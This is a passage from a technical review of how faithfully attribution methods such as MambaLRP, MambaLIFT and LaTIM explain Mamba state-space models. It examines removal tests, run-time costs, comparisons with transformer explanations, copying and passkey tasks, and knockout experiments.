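Perturbation tests also ignore the size of the scores, since they use only the order. With blanks as replacements, the frozen-coefficient scores for the example were 0.122, 0.018 and 0.100, and MambaLIFT's midpoint rule gave 0.471, −0.330 and 0.100. Both rank token 1 first, then token 3, then token 2:

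| Order of removal | None removed | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1, then 3, then 2 | 0.241 | 0.118 | 0.018 | 0 |
| Token 2, then 3, then 1 | 0.241 | 0.919 | 0.819 | 0 |

ΔA^F is 0.534 for both methods, so the test can't distinguish a method that detects token 2's erasure from one that misses it.

Ranking by absolute score makes this worse. The midpoint rule's order becomes token 1, token 2, token 3, and its ΔA^F drops to 0.247 because its scores reflect the erasure. The frozen scores are all positive, so their order and result stay the same. Kakati and Puhan rank pixels by absolute score, as does *Tracing the Evidence*, so their protocol may understate MambaLIFT's advantage. How often this happens in a trained model is unknown.

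Removing a token changes what the model writes to its state, keeps there and reads from it, while MambaLRP gives credit only for what the model writes. MambaLRP's high scores on these tests still suggest that erasure did not dominate the classifiers' outputs, since its rankings would probably have done badly otherwise. Tokens with important content may also tend to have important effects on the state, in which case the rankings would be nearly right even though the relevance scores leave out what the model keeps and reads.

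### Cost

The methods differ more clearly in run time than in some of the faithfulness scores. On the 130-million-parameter Mamba without optimised GPU code, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured 0.43 seconds per explanation for MambaLRP, 2.7 for Mamba-Attribution and 23 for SmoothGrad. With the optimised code, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients each took about one second, still some 30 times as long as MambaLRP.

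Kakati and Puhan timed their methods on VMamba-T with a consumer graphics card:

| Method | Seconds per image | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0.027 | 0.15 |
| MambaLRP | 0.056 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients, 30 points, one reference | 0.191 | 1.18 |
| MambaLIFT, one reference | 2.17 | 0.54 |
| MambaLIFT, four references in turn | 8.66 | 0.54 |
| MambaLIFT, four references at once | 3.17 | 2.26 |

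The faithfulness scores for MambaLIFT come from the version with four references, which takes more than 50 times as long as MambaLRP, although avoiding 64-bit arithmetic could narrow the gap. At present, users who only need a ranking of the pixels get nearly the same quality from MambaLRP in far less time.

### Larger and hybrid models

The 2.8-billion-parameter classifiers of 2024 appear to be the largest Mamba language models on which anyone has published a removal test of these methods. No such test seems to exist for Mamba-attention hybrids such as Nemotron 3 or Granite 4.0. The nearest result is Liang and colleagues' deletion test on Qwen3.5-9B, whose recurrent layers use Gated DeltaNet instead of Mamba.

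LaTIM has no ΔA^F score because Pitorro and Treviso tested it in other ways. They trained small models to copy a string, so they knew which source token each output should depend on. They also compared translation models' scores with word alignments. Their copying results reverse the 2024 ranking. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, MambaLRP scored 0.40 for Mamba, Ali and colleagues' S6 matrix scored 0.84, and LaTIM's norm scored 0.88. An important difference is that MambaLRP explains the whole model's output, while the other two scores come from the one layer where Pitorro and Treviso observed copying. They also warn that hybrid layers and more complex gates might need an adapted version of LaTIM.

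*Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* also edits the text, in experiments on Mamba models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. It measures how each token's influence score changes when the prompt changes, but doesn't check whether removing high-scoring tokens changes the output. Prompts with the critical information at the end got the highest average influence scores, and the paper recommends putting important instructions last. That advice needs to be tested on the model's answers, because the score treats the coefficients as constants and by construction gives later tokens less time to fade. The task type with the highest influence scored only 1.11 to 1.13 times as much as the one with the lowest. The paper takes this as a sign that Mamba uses its input in a stable way across tasks, but a measure that hardly responds to the task would produce the same numbers.

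## Comparisons with explanations of transformers

The removal tests so far compared explanation methods on the same model. It is harder to test whether token scores for Mamba are as faithful as those for transformers, because the explanations are of different networks. Ali and colleagues tried this comparison in 2024 with image classifiers, and Zimerman and colleagues repeated it with the whole-layer matrix H in place of the S6 matrix α.

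### Vision Mamba and a vision transformer

Both groups explained the predictions of Vim-S and of DeiT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, on the ImageNet validation images. They turned each model's attention matrices into patch scores in three ways. *Raw attention* averages the matrices over the layers, and *rollout* multiplies them. *Attribution* uses Mamba-Attribution for Vim-S and Transformer-Attribution for DeiT-S, both of which weight the matrices by gradients of the class score. They then blacked out 10% to 90% of the pixels in order of their scores and measured the model's accuracy.

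The table gives the area under the accuracy curve, in percent, for both orders of removal. A better explanation has a larger gap between the two areas, just as it has a larger ΔA^F. Neither paper reports this gap, so the gaps below are calculated from the unrounded figures.

| Method | Pixels removed first | DeiT-S | Vim-S, S6 matrix | Vim-S, whole-layer matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | Most relevant | 20.7 | 17.3 | 13.3 |
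| | Least relevant | 40.8 | 34.0 | 47.7 |
| | Gap | 20.1 | 16.8 | 34.4 |
| Rollout | Most relevant | 20.6 | 18.8 | 12.8 |
| | Least relevant | 43.5 | 41.9 | 50.0 |
| | Gap | 22.9 | 23.1 | 37.2 |
| Attribution | Most relevant | 15.4 | 16.6 | 11.4 |
| | Least relevant | 48.1 | 39.6 | 51.3 |
| | Gap | 32.7 | 23.0 | 40.0 |

With the S6 matrix, Vim-S matched DeiT-S on rollout, but trailed slightly on raw attention and by almost ten points on attribution. With the whole-layer matrix, it led on all three methods. Even its raw attention, the crudest of the three, had a larger gap than the transformer's best method. Neither paper gives error bars, but the differences are large.

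Ali and colleagues warn that such a table does not prove that one model is more explainable than another. They noticed that Vim-S with the S6 matrix tended to score low in both orders of patch removal, and suggested that Mamba might simply be more sensitive to blacked-out patches. That sensitivity can change both areas and the gap between them.

Suppose each picture has ten patches, only one of which contains the object, and two classifiers are both 80% accurate on complete pictures. Both drop to zero when the object's patch is removed. Removing any other patch doesn't affect the first classifier but lowers the second's accuracy by 8 points. An explanation that ranks the object's patch first is perfect for both models. Averaged over the removal of one to nine patches, both models score 0 when the highest-ranked patches are removed first. When the lowest-ranked patches are removed first, the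 first model scores 80 and the second scores 40. The same perfect explanation therefore gets a gap of 80 on one model and 40 on the other.

The later results suggest that sensitivity to black patches was not the main reason for Vim-S's low scores in 2024. Zimerman and colleagues used the same kind of model and masking and changed only the ranking. With the least relevant pixels removed first, the area under the accuracy curve rose from 39.6 to 51.3. Vim-S evidently copes with black patches when they cover unimportant parts of the image, so the S6 matrix was ranking some important patches too low.

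Even so, the new lead over DeiT-S could still come partly from differences between the models. Removing patches in random order would show how fragile each model is, but neither paper reports this for the test. Ali and colleagues also suggested blurring patches instead of blacking them out, but Zimerman and colleagues didn't do this.

Another difference between the models might favour Vim-S. Ali and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between the vectors at different image positions, and at every relative depth it was lower in Vim-S than in the transformer. If all the positions hold similar vectors, a large weight on one of them gives little information about the patch at that position. They attribute the transformer's greater similarity to softmax, but they didn't test whether the similarity affects the quality of the explanations. The models also differ in depth, since Vim-S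 has 24 layers and the transformer has 12.

### Agreement with object outlines

The same two papers also compared the heat-maps with the true object outlines that accompany the photographs in ImageNet-Segmentation. *Pixel accuracy* is the share of pixels that the map correctly assigns to object or background. *Mean intersection-over-union* (mIoU) divides the area covered by both the map and the object by the area covered by either. *Mean average precision* (mAP) measures how well the map ranks object pixels above background pixels.

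| Method | Measure | DeiT-S | Vim-S, S6 matrix | Vim-S, whole-layer matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | Pixel accuracy | 59.7 | 67.6 | 67.7 |
| | mAP | 77.3 | 74.9 | 80.0 |
| | mIoU | 36.9 | 45.1 | 47.3 |
| Rollout | Pixel accuracy | 66.8 | 71.0 | 76.4 |
| | mAP | 80.3 | 80.8 | 83.9 |
| | mIoU | 47.9 | 51.5 | 58.5 |
| Attribution | Pixel accuracy | 79.3 | 74.7 | 79.6 |
| | mAP | 84.9 | 81.7 | 86.4 |
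| | mIoU | 60.6 | 54.2 | 62.5 |

With the whole-layer matrix, Vim-S again scored higher on every row, but on attribution, the strongest method for both models, it led by only 0.3 to 1.9 points. A change of implementation can produce a difference that large. In an ablation, Zimerman and colleagues scored Mamba-Attribution with the S6 matrix alone and got a pixel accuracy of 72.4 and an mIoU of 53.2, while the table above gives 74.7 and 54.2 for what appears to be the same method. The two architectures therefore perform about equally well on this test.

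The ablation also shows where the gain from the whole-layer matrix comes from:

| Matrix used in Mamba-Attribution | mIoU |
|---|---|
| S6 only | 53.2 |
| Without the convolution | 50.6 |
| Without the gate | 55.8 |
| Without SiLU | 62.4 |
| Whole layer | 62.5 |

Adding only the gate to S6 made the maps worse, adding only the convolution improved them by less than three points, and adding both improved them by more than nine. Nobody has explained this interaction. The ablation covers only segmentation, so the gate and the convolution may contribute differently to the removal scores.

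An object's outline is the wrong target for testing faithfulness, because a classifier may rely on something outside the object. In one photograph classified by Vim-S, MambaLRP highlighted a watermark in Chinese characters, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues interpret as a spurious cue that the model had learned. If they are right, a faithful map should highlight the watermark, and it would score lower on segmentation than a map that covered only the object and hid the fault. High segmentation scores mainly show that a map is useful for locating objects.

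Zimerman and colleagues fine-tuned Vim-S and DeiT-S on the Pascal VOC 2012 photographs and turned their heat-maps into rough object masks of the kind used to train segmentation models. The Vim-S masks reached an mIoU of 52.1, against 36.0 for DeiT-S, though DeiT-S did better on some classes, such as cats, where it scored 61.3 against 48.3. ToCo, a method built on DeiT-S that takes several training stages, reached an mIoU of 61.1 overall. The comparison between Vim-S and DeiT-S doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the Vim-S masks came from Mamba-Attribution and the DeiT-S masks from class activation maps, an older and coarser technique. The paper leaves out Transformer-Attribution, which would have been the natural counterpart to Mamba-Attribution.

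### Film reviews and other text

The evidence for language models is more limited. Ali and colleagues compared a 130-million-parameter Mamba with BERT on IMDb film reviews, using classifiers of similar accuracy. In the activation test, they started from a review made only of unknown-word markers, restored the most relevant words first and tracked the probability of the correct class. In the pruning test, they replaced the least relevant words first and measured how much the output changed. They report that Mamba-Attribution did about as well as Transformer-Attribution and sometimes better, but they present these results only as curves. They plotted the two models on separate graphs because the logits have different scales and the models react differently to random changes in the text. They call the transformer BERT-large but link to a smaller BERT-base checkpoint.

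Zimerman and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the whole-layer matrix and added an RWKV model of 430 million parameters. The whole-layer matrix beat the S6 matrix on Mamba, and including the gate helped consistently. They describe the RWKV results as comparable to those for Mamba and BERT, again judging only from curves. RWKV is the only gated linear RNN besides Mamba on which they ran a removal test. Griffin appears in their heat-maps without a faithfulness score, and RetNet and HGRN appear only as formulas. Their claim of state-of-the-art attribution for "an entire family of models" therefore rests mostly on results for Mamba.

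The paper reports the gain from the whole-layer matrix on two larger Mamba models, with 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters, which answered school science questions from the ARC-Easy set without fine-tuning. The activation scores rose by about 2%, from 0.915 to 0.934 for one model and from 0.918 to 0.939 for the other. The pruning errors fell by 10% and 13%, from 1.765 to 1.588 and from 1.239 to 1.082. The caption to these results reverses the directions, which would mean the new matrix did worse on all four measurements. The definitions of the tests support the text, because restoring the right words should raise the probability of the correct answer and removing irrelevant ones should barely change the output. The gain is much smaller than the one on images.

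The whole-layer matrix also helped a little in a practical application. AMPLIFY is a technique that uses explanations of a smaller proxy model to improve the worked examples in a prompt. Zimerman and colleagues used a 790-million-parameter Mamba as the proxy and tested the resulting prompts on the 1.3- and 2.8-billion-parameter models, with three reasoning datasets. On Snarks, a test of recognising sarcasm, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 44.5% without AMPLIFY to 53.1% with explanations from the S6 matrix and 56.2% with the whole-layer matrix. Averaged over all six combinations of model and dataset, accuracy was 1.2 points higher with the whole-layer matrix than with the S6 matrix, which already gave most of the improvement. These gains do not establish that the explanations are faithful, because an explanation can be useful without being faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's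 example of random highlighting showed.

### Where people look

In October 2026, Stefani and colleagues compared explanations of three architectures with recordings of people's eye movements. They trained ResNet-50 (a convolutional network), ViT-Base (a vision transformer) and ViM-Base (a Vision Mamba model) to recognise 200 species of birds, three categories of chest X-ray and seven facial expressions. They did not use the gaze data for training.

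The recordings came from different kinds of viewing. For the birds, 25 non-experts looked at pairs of similar species and then had three seconds to classify one picture. One radiologist read the 1,083 X-rays. For the faces, 20 people looked freely at 120 portraits and were not asked to identify the emotion.

Stefani and colleagues set negative relevance to zero, rescaled each map so that its values summed to 1, and compared it with the gaze map in three ways. *Jensen-Shannon similarity* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much two distributions overlap. *Chi-square similarity* also measures overlap but runs from −1 to 1. *Pearson correlation* measures whether the maps rise and fall in the same places. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon similarity, followed by the correlation, on test images:

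| Model and explanation | Birds | X-rays | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.61 / 0.74 | 0.55 / 0.15 | 0.62 / 0.68 |
| ViT-Base, Transformer-Attribution | 0.54 / 0.60 | 0.48 / 0.16 | 0.54 / 0.46 |
| ViT-Base with most weights frozen, Transformer-Attribution | 0.52 / 0.57 | 0.65 / −0.04 | 0.44 / 0.28 |
| ViM-Base, MambaLRP | 0.34 / 0.13 | 0.82 / −0.01 | 0.36 / −0.11 |

Mamba came last on birds and faces. On X-rays, its maps overlapped most with the radiologist's gaze, but their correlation with it was zero. Stefani and colleagues conclude that the X-ray maps identify the right regions but don't show how much attention each should get. Their abstract describes Mamba as having "strong explainability in medical tasks".

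A map that located nothing in particular could have produced these scores too. Suppose the radiologist's gaze falls on four regions of an X-ray in proportions of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the model's map assigns them 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. The correlation is zero, and the region the radiologist looked at least ties for the highest value in the map. But because both distributions are spread over the whole picture, the Jensen-Shannon similarity is 0.95 and the chi-square similarity is 0.87. ViM-Base's chi-square similarity on the X-rays was also 0.87. Stefani and colleagues describe the X-ray maps of the transformer and Mamba as extremely localised, which is hard to reconcile with such a high overlap unless the radiologist looked at little else.

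The doubt grows because ViM-Base classified only 63.6% of the X-rays correctly, compared with 81.3% for ViT-Base, and a faithful explanation of a weak model need not resemble an expert's gaze. On X-rays, the frozen transformer, in which Stefani and colleagues trained only the classification token and the final layer, has fairly high overlap and no correlation, like Mamba. They froze ViM-Base in the same way, so the pattern may come partly from the training rather than the architecture. On birds and faces, Mamba trails the frozen transformer too.

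Even there, the comparison mixes the effect of the architecture with that of the explanation method. Grad-CAM produces a 14 × 14 grid of scores and Transformer-Attribution a 28 × 28 grid, both smoothly enlarged to full size, while MambaLRP scores individual pixels. Gaze maps are smooth, so they resemble a blurred explanation more than a grainy one, whether or not the blurred one is faithful. The version of MambaLRP that Stefani and colleagues describe also freezes the gate, which lowered removal scores on ImageNet.

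The differences in method also weaken a second conclusion. On birds, the maps for ResNet-50 and ViT-Base had a correlation of 0.74 with each other, but only 0.16 with those for ViM-Base. Stefani and colleagues take this as a sign that Mamba processes images by a fundamentally different logic. They could have checked this by explaining all three models with a single method, such as covering one patch at a time and recording the change in the output, but they didn't. The study has no removal tests of any kind, so its scores measure agreement with people. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that resembling human gaze doesn't make an explanation better. In their own results, freezing the transformer raised its overlap with the radiologist from 0.48 to 0.65 while its accuracy fell from 81.3% to 73.8%.

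### Relevance in Llama and Mamba

In an appendix to *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used relevance scores to compare how far back in long prompts models draw information. They gave Llama-2, Llama-3 and the 130-million-parameter Mamba passages of up to about 8,000 tokens from the question-answering dataset HotpotQA, had each model generate ten more tokens, and recorded the positions of the most relevant input tokens. For the Llama models, they used the 2022 relevance-propagation rules that freeze the attention weights and the normalisation divisor.

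Llama-2 spread its relevance most evenly over the whole prompt, but it had been trained on contexts of 4,096 tokens and produced repetitive nonsense beyond that length. Its tokens with high LRP relevance were mostly line breaks and start-of-text markers, so the even spread wasn't a sign of good memory. Llama-3 and Mamba both relied mainly on tokens near the end, though Llama-3 made more use of tokens at middle distances. Some relevant tokens for Mamba were far back in the prompt, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues take as evidence that Mamba uses long-range information.

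This evidence is modest. The largest model is about 60 times the size of the smallest, and the two were trained differently. In one example with 8,000 tokens, Llama-3 named two of a shopping mall's main stores, while Mamba wrote that the mall was "in the heart of the city", a phrase that may have depended very little on the prompt. The experiment also assumes that the relevance scores are faithful for every model, so it can't show whether they are more faithful for one architecture than another.

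The second comparison concerns gender bias. The researchers took the five most relevant tokens for each biography in the Medical BIOS set and counted the gendered words among them. They set their Mamba results beside figures for three transformers from an earlier study:

| Model | Nurse | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.042 | 0.001 |
| Mamba, 130 million parameters | 0.058 | 0.009 |
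| RoBERTa base | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| T5 base | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| GPT-2 base | 0.24 | 0.14 |

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues conclude that both Mamba models depend less on gendered words than all three transformers do. But the smaller Mamba's figures round to exactly those of RoBERTa, so architecture can't explain the difference between the two groups. The result also depends on the explanation method. MambaLRP's gate rule tends to favour the most recent position, and if the last token takes one of the five places, fewer are left for words like "she". Deleting the gendered words and checking whether the predicted occupation changes would measure the dependence more directly.

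### The age of the transformer baseline

The transformer scores in the image comparisons come from old methods, Rollout (2020) and Transformer-Attribution (2021). Stefani and colleagues were still using Transformer-Attribution in October 2026. None of these studies ran AttnLRP, although Achtibat et al. published it a month before the first preprint on Mamba's hidden attention. The whole-layer matrix beats Transformer-Attribution, but that doesn't show it would beat the best available explanation of DeiT-S.

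It is unclear how much harder AttnLRP would be to beat. In You and colleagues' tests on BERT, freezing the attention weights did at least as well as AttnLRP. AttnLRP is the newest method, but it may not be the strongest baseline for every model, so a fair comparison would include both.

The Mamba side of the comparison is out of date too. In Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' removal tests on Vim-S, MambaLRP did far better than Mamba-Attribution with the S6 matrix. They didn't test the whole-layer matrix, and Zimerman and colleagues didn't test MambaLRP. The two groups' results can't be combined because one tracked the logit of the predicted class and the other tracked accuracy. So it isn't known whether MambaLRP or the whole-layer matrix explains Vim-S better, or how either compares with AttnLRP on DeiT-S.

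Most of what a direct test needs already exists. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the same removal measure as Achtibat et al., so researchers could run MambaLRP and the whole-layer matrix on Vim-S, and AttnLRP and frozen-weight LRP on DeiT-S, using the same photographs. They would need to rescale the logits, add a random removal order for each model, and try more than one replacement for the removed pixels.

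Differences in sensitivity would remain, but using a hybrid language model could avoid them. If one network contains both attention and Mamba-2 layers, every explanation is tested on the same damaged inputs. Researchers could then change the relevance rule in one kind of layer at a time and see which change improves the removal score more.

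## Known-answer tasks and interventions inside the model

Removal tests score a token ranking by how the model responds to damaged inputs, but nobody knows beforehand which tokens should rank first. Some tasks are designed so that the correct tokens are known. For example, when a model repeats a random string, the information for the third copied token can only come from the third token of the original.

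### Copying and translation

The copying test that Pitorro and Treviso built for LaTIM has a known answer. Their models had 13 million parameters and repeated a string of 50 tokens after a separator. The correct map links each copied token to its source token and that token's two neighbours. They measured how well each method ranked these pairs above the others. *AUC* is the chance that a correct pair outscores an incorrect one. *Average precision* and *recall at K* depend more on which pairs reach the top of the ranking.

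| Method | Mamba: AUC / precision / recall | Mamba-2: AUC / precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| S6 matrix | 0.84 / 0.36 / 0.22 | 0.79 / 0.49 / 0.39 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 0.83 / 0.31 / 0.19 | 0.79 / 0.47 / 0.39 |
| MambaLRP | 0.40 / 0.22 / 0.20 | – |
| LaTIM, norm | 0.88 / 0.41 / 0.27 | 0.98 / 0.86 / 0.74 |
| LaTIM, ALTI | 0.86 / 0.47 / 0.36 | 0.85 / 0.71 / 0.63 |
| LaTIM, ALTI-Logit | 0.85 / 0.44 / 0.31 | 0.87 / 0.70 / 0.61 |

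MambaLRP's AUC is worse than chance, but its recall is about the same as that of the S6 matrix, so its top-ranked pairs were about as accurate and the low AUC came from further down the ranking. This may be because its scores are signed. If a source token lowered the score of the copied token, MambaLRP ranks the pair below all the irrelevant ones, whereas a norm can't be negative. The single-layer methods also benefited from using the layer where copying happens (layer 4 in Mamba and layer 3 in Mamba-2).

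Their translation test gives a closer result. They compared token scores with word alignments, using an error rate where 0 is perfect. With gold-standard German–English alignments, MambaLRP's error was 0.50 on a 130-million-parameter Mamba and 0.47 on a 370-million-parameter one. LaTIM's norm scored 0.46 and 0.44, and the S6 matrix scored 0.84 and 0.85. With alignments from an automatic tool, the gap between MambaLRP and LaTIM's norm was much wider. On the smaller model, their errors were 0.65 and 0.47. LaTIM's figures are for its best layer, while MambaLRP's cover the whole model.

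Word alignments are also less reliable ground truth than copying tasks. To translate the German "sie" as "she", "it" or "they", a model has to use other words in the sentence, but an alignment links only the pronouns. A faithful explanation would include those other words and score worse as a result.

### Passkeys

In a *needle-in-a-haystack* test, the model must find one fact in a long stretch of filler. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues hid a passkey among repeated sentences such as "The grass is green" and prompted a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba, fine-tuned to follow instructions, to complete "The passkey is". They placed the passkey at eleven depths in contexts of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. They did not test longer contexts because the model had been fine-tuned on contexts of 2,048 tokens.

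Ordinary retrieval accuracy counts correct answers. *MambaLRP: Explaining Selective State Space Sequence Models* also reports an *explanation-based retrieval accuracy*, which checks whether the positions of the two tokens that MambaLRP ranks highest match the needle's. The measure uses two tokens because the top token was usually the one just before the generated token, and the evidence for the passkey usually came second. The test therefore depends, in effect, on a single token. The paper plots the accuracies and concludes that MambaLRP accurately captures the information the model used.

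This is good evidence that MambaLRP can find a relevant token in a long prompt. The needle in the printed example has about 17 tokens, so two random picks from 2,048 would hit it less than 2% of the time. But the filler contains no numbers, so a method that favoured unusual tokens would also find the needle. A second passkey with a different label would make the test harder.

In one example, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues include a deliberate decoy. The text opens with "Pass the key to room 6300" and later gives the passkey, which is also 6300. The model answered correctly, but MambaLRP attributed the second half of the number, "300", to the room number. The researchers interpret this as a correct answer drawn from the wrong text, which measuring accuracy alone would not reveal.

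By that point the model had already written "6", and both places in the text continue "6" with "300", so the model may instead have found the passkey correctly and then completed the number from its first occurrence. MambaLRP may also have credited the wrong copy of an identical token. Changing the room number to 6400 would help separate these possibilities, because a model that relied on the room number should then tend to change its answer. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues don't report such a test, so a low explanation-based accuracy could mean that the model used the wrong text or that the explanation was wrong.

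Pitorro and Treviso studied harder versions of the task with Mamba-2. Given one prompt with several labelled passkeys, the model answered 4612365 instead of 5661907. LaTIM's map showed that the 370-million-parameter model did not focus consistently on the correct key, while the S6 matrix often highlighted misleading tokens. Pitorro and Treviso also report that when the correct key came first, accuracy fell by 38% with two keys and by up to 101% with four. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100% in relative terms, so they must have calculated the 101% figure another way.

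Their other case study asked models for the three most frequent made-up words in a passage, and models of up to 1.4 billion parameters struggled. When the model wrote the two most frequent words, LaTIM gave high scores to the text before them, but it didn't do so for the third. Its scores for repeated words also faded with distance, which Pitorro and Treviso suggest may explain why the models count badly. Both explanations are reasonable hypotheses, but they didn't test them by moving the repeated words closer together or by changing what the recurrence retains. They also say that explanations are harder to assess on retrieval tasks.

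### Findings without an answer key

Researchers have also used these scores to look for behaviour that nobody had planted. None of the four most notable findings came with an independent check.

The most striking example is the watermark that MambaLRP highlighted in one ImageNet photograph. The other methods Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tried missed it or highlighted only part of it. Covering the watermark would test whether it influenced Vim-S's prediction for that photograph. Pasting it onto photographs of other objects would test whether the model had learned a general shortcut. Without either test, the finding is promising but unconfirmed.

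In occupation prediction, gendered words made up 0.058 of the top five words for nurses in the smaller Mamba and 0.24 in GPT-2. That is about one gendered word in every three or four biographies for Mamba and more than one in each biography for GPT-2. All of Mamba's gendered words were female. The count reflects only whether a word reached the top five, so a "she" that decided the prediction counts the same as one that barely mattered.

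The finding that some of the tokens relevant to Mamba's output lay far back in prompts of up to 8,192 tokens comes from 127 passages. In one case, the model completed an album's release date as 1972, and MambaLRP highlighted earlier dates, including evidence for 1972. Replacing that evidence with another year would show whether the model's answer depended on it.

Shirali and Narasimhan (2025) applied the implicit attention matrix to biology in *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA*. Their model, PUMBA, evaluates whether a predicted arrangement of two proteins resembles the real one. It converts the surfaces where the proteins meet into images of properties such as electric charge and hydropathy (how strongly a region repels water), and a separate Vision Mamba branch processes each group of properties. Vision Mamba replaces the vision transformer used in an earlier model, PIsToN.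 This change raised AUC from 64.8 to 68.8 on the hardest of eight benchmark sets, but AUC fell slightly on three of the others.

To explain a prediction, Shirali and Narasimhan averaged the implicit attention maps over channels and layers and marked the pixels with high values. In the one pair of identical protein chains they show, PUMBA and PIsToN both gave the most attention to hydropathy, and the marked parts of the protein were mostly water-repelling. Shirali and Narasimhan say this confirms that the model's attention is correct. The example shows that the map is plausible, since water-repelling regions are common where proteins bind, and that it agrees with another attention map. Averaging over layers is the raw-attention method, which had the smallest removal gap of the three methods that Zimerman and colleagues tried on Vim-S.

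Each group of properties has its own branch, so one could easily check this directly by replacing the hydropathy image with a constant and measuring how far the score falls. The published cut-off looks like a misprint. It keeps pixels with a standardised value of at least −1.96, which is about 97.5% of them if the values are normally distributed, so the intended value was probably +1.96.

### Blocking a link between tokens

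All the checks proposed so far change the input, but one can also change the computation. In *attention knockout*, a technique from research on transformers, researchers block attention from one position to another and measure the effect on the output. The obvious equivalent for Mamba is to set chosen entries of the implicit matrix to zero.

Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) did this for factual prompts in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*. In a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the subject is "The Eiffel Tower", and the relation is the part that specifies which fact to look up. They cut the flow of information into the last position from the subject, the relation, the first token or the last token itself, over a window of neighbouring layers, and recorded the relative change in the probability of the correct next word. Sliding the window through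 the network shows at what depth a link matters. They tested several sizes of Mamba and Mamba-2, with GPT-2 as a transformer baseline.

With windows of nine layers, Mamba relied strongly on the last token and very little on early ones. In Mamba-2, influence was spread more evenly across tokens, which Endy and colleagues interpret as a sign that it integrates context better. The largest models had nearly the same number of parameters (2.8 and 2.7 billion), so size is unlikely to explain the difference.

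Comparing Mamba with GPT-2 is less straightforward. A transformer block processes each token separately in its MLP, which attention knockout leaves in place. A Mamba block has no MLP, so cutting the last token's link to itself also removes much of the block's processing of that token. In addition, the usual method for transformers sets the attention score to minus infinity before softmax, so the remaining weights increase to keep their sum at one, whereas in Mamba the other entries stay the same and the output loses that token's contribution.

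Within one layer, a knockout measures exactly what the frozen matrix contains, because setting an entry to zero removes that token's contribution and nothing else. In the three-token example, cutting token 2 would leave its erasure of token 1 in place, so a knockout can't detect that erasure, which the matrix doesn't show either. Later layers recompute Δ, B and C from the changed vectors, so the measured effect includes responses that frozen-coefficient methods leave out. A large fall in the correct word's probability is therefore evidence that the model used the link. If the probability doesn't change, the token may still have mattered through what it erased, or its information may have travelled through another position.

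Information can also get past a cut through the convolution. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) considered subtracting a single entry and found it difficult to block the flow between two particular tokens this way. One reason, shown in the three-token example, is that the convolution carries part of token 1 into position 2, where the recurrence reads it. Token 1 contributes 0.415 to y₃ in total, but only 0.122 passes through its own column, so the cut leaves 71% of the contribution in place. Cutting a whole phrase reduces the leak, because most of the carried pieces land on other words in the phrase. Cutting entries of the whole-block matrix H would prevent the leak within the block.

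*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* also applies ROME, which rewrites one weight matrix so that a language model gives a new fact, for example that Michael Jordan played soccer. A good edit also holds when the prompt is reworded and doesn't change the model's answers about other athletes. The paper reports successful edits over a range of layers, with the best results from the block's output projection. In early layers, edits to the projection feeding the main branch also changed other facts, and edits to the gate's projection became unpredictable after layer 30. A successful edit shows that changing one matrix is enough to change an answer, but the original fact may depend on other matrices too. The edit also doesn't score the tokens in a prompt.

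Running MambaLRP on the same factual prompts would show whether the phrases with the most relevance are also the ones that damage the prediction most when their links to the last position are cut. A disagreement with the knockout results would be hard to interpret for a single link, because information leaks through the convolution, but easier for a whole subject.

### Resetting a mechanism

*MambaLIFT* divides relevance among mechanisms (selection, content, skip and memory) as well as pixels, so Kakati and Puhan tested whether a mechanism with a large share also has a large effect. Working on one block of VMamba-T at a time, they reset a mechanism to the values it takes on the reference image, left the other computations unchanged and recorded how far the class score fell. To reset memory, they replaced the old state at each step with the reference state, so a change caused by the photograph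 could not carry over to later steps.

They then ranked the results by relevance and by fall in score and correlated the two rankings:

| Mechanism reset | Noise references | Average colour | Blurred image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content (the values written to the state) | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Skip | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Selection (Δ, B and C together) | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Only Δ | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
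| Only B | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Only C | −0.16 | −0.22 | −0.04 |
| Memory | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| All of the above except memory | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

The relevance of content roughly predicts the effect of resetting it. The relevance of selection and memory is not a useful predictor, although crediting those two was the main reason for going beyond frozen coefficients. The results for Δ alone are a little better, except with the blurred reference.

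A programming error is unlikely to explain the disagreement between relevance and the effect of a reset. When Kakati and Puhan chose a reference almost identical to the image and used the plain proportional rule in the convolutions, the two differed by at most 0.14%. The disagreement appears only when the image and the reference are far apart, as they are in any real explanation.

### Small changes and large ones

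The cause is the joint effect of factors that change together. In the earlier product, where a rises from 1 to 3 and b from 2 to 5, MambaLIFT gives a relevance of 7 to a and 6 to b. Resetting a to 1 while b stays at 5 lowers the product by 10, and resetting b to 2 while a stays at 3 lowers it by 9. Each reset removes the whole joint effect of 6, while each factor's relevance includes only half of it. The two drops add up to 19, although the product rose by 13, because they count the joint effect twice.

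If the changes are a hundred times smaller, a rises from 1 to 1.02 and b from 2 to 2.03. The relevance of a is then 0.0403 and the effect of resetting it is 0.0406, less than 1% apart. This happens because the separate effects shrink by a factor of 100 but the joint effect shrinks by a factor of 10,000. So any rule that matches the gradient in the limit will agree with resets for small enough changes, however it divides the joint effect. Agreement on small changes confirms the derivatives but doesn't test how the rule handles large changes.

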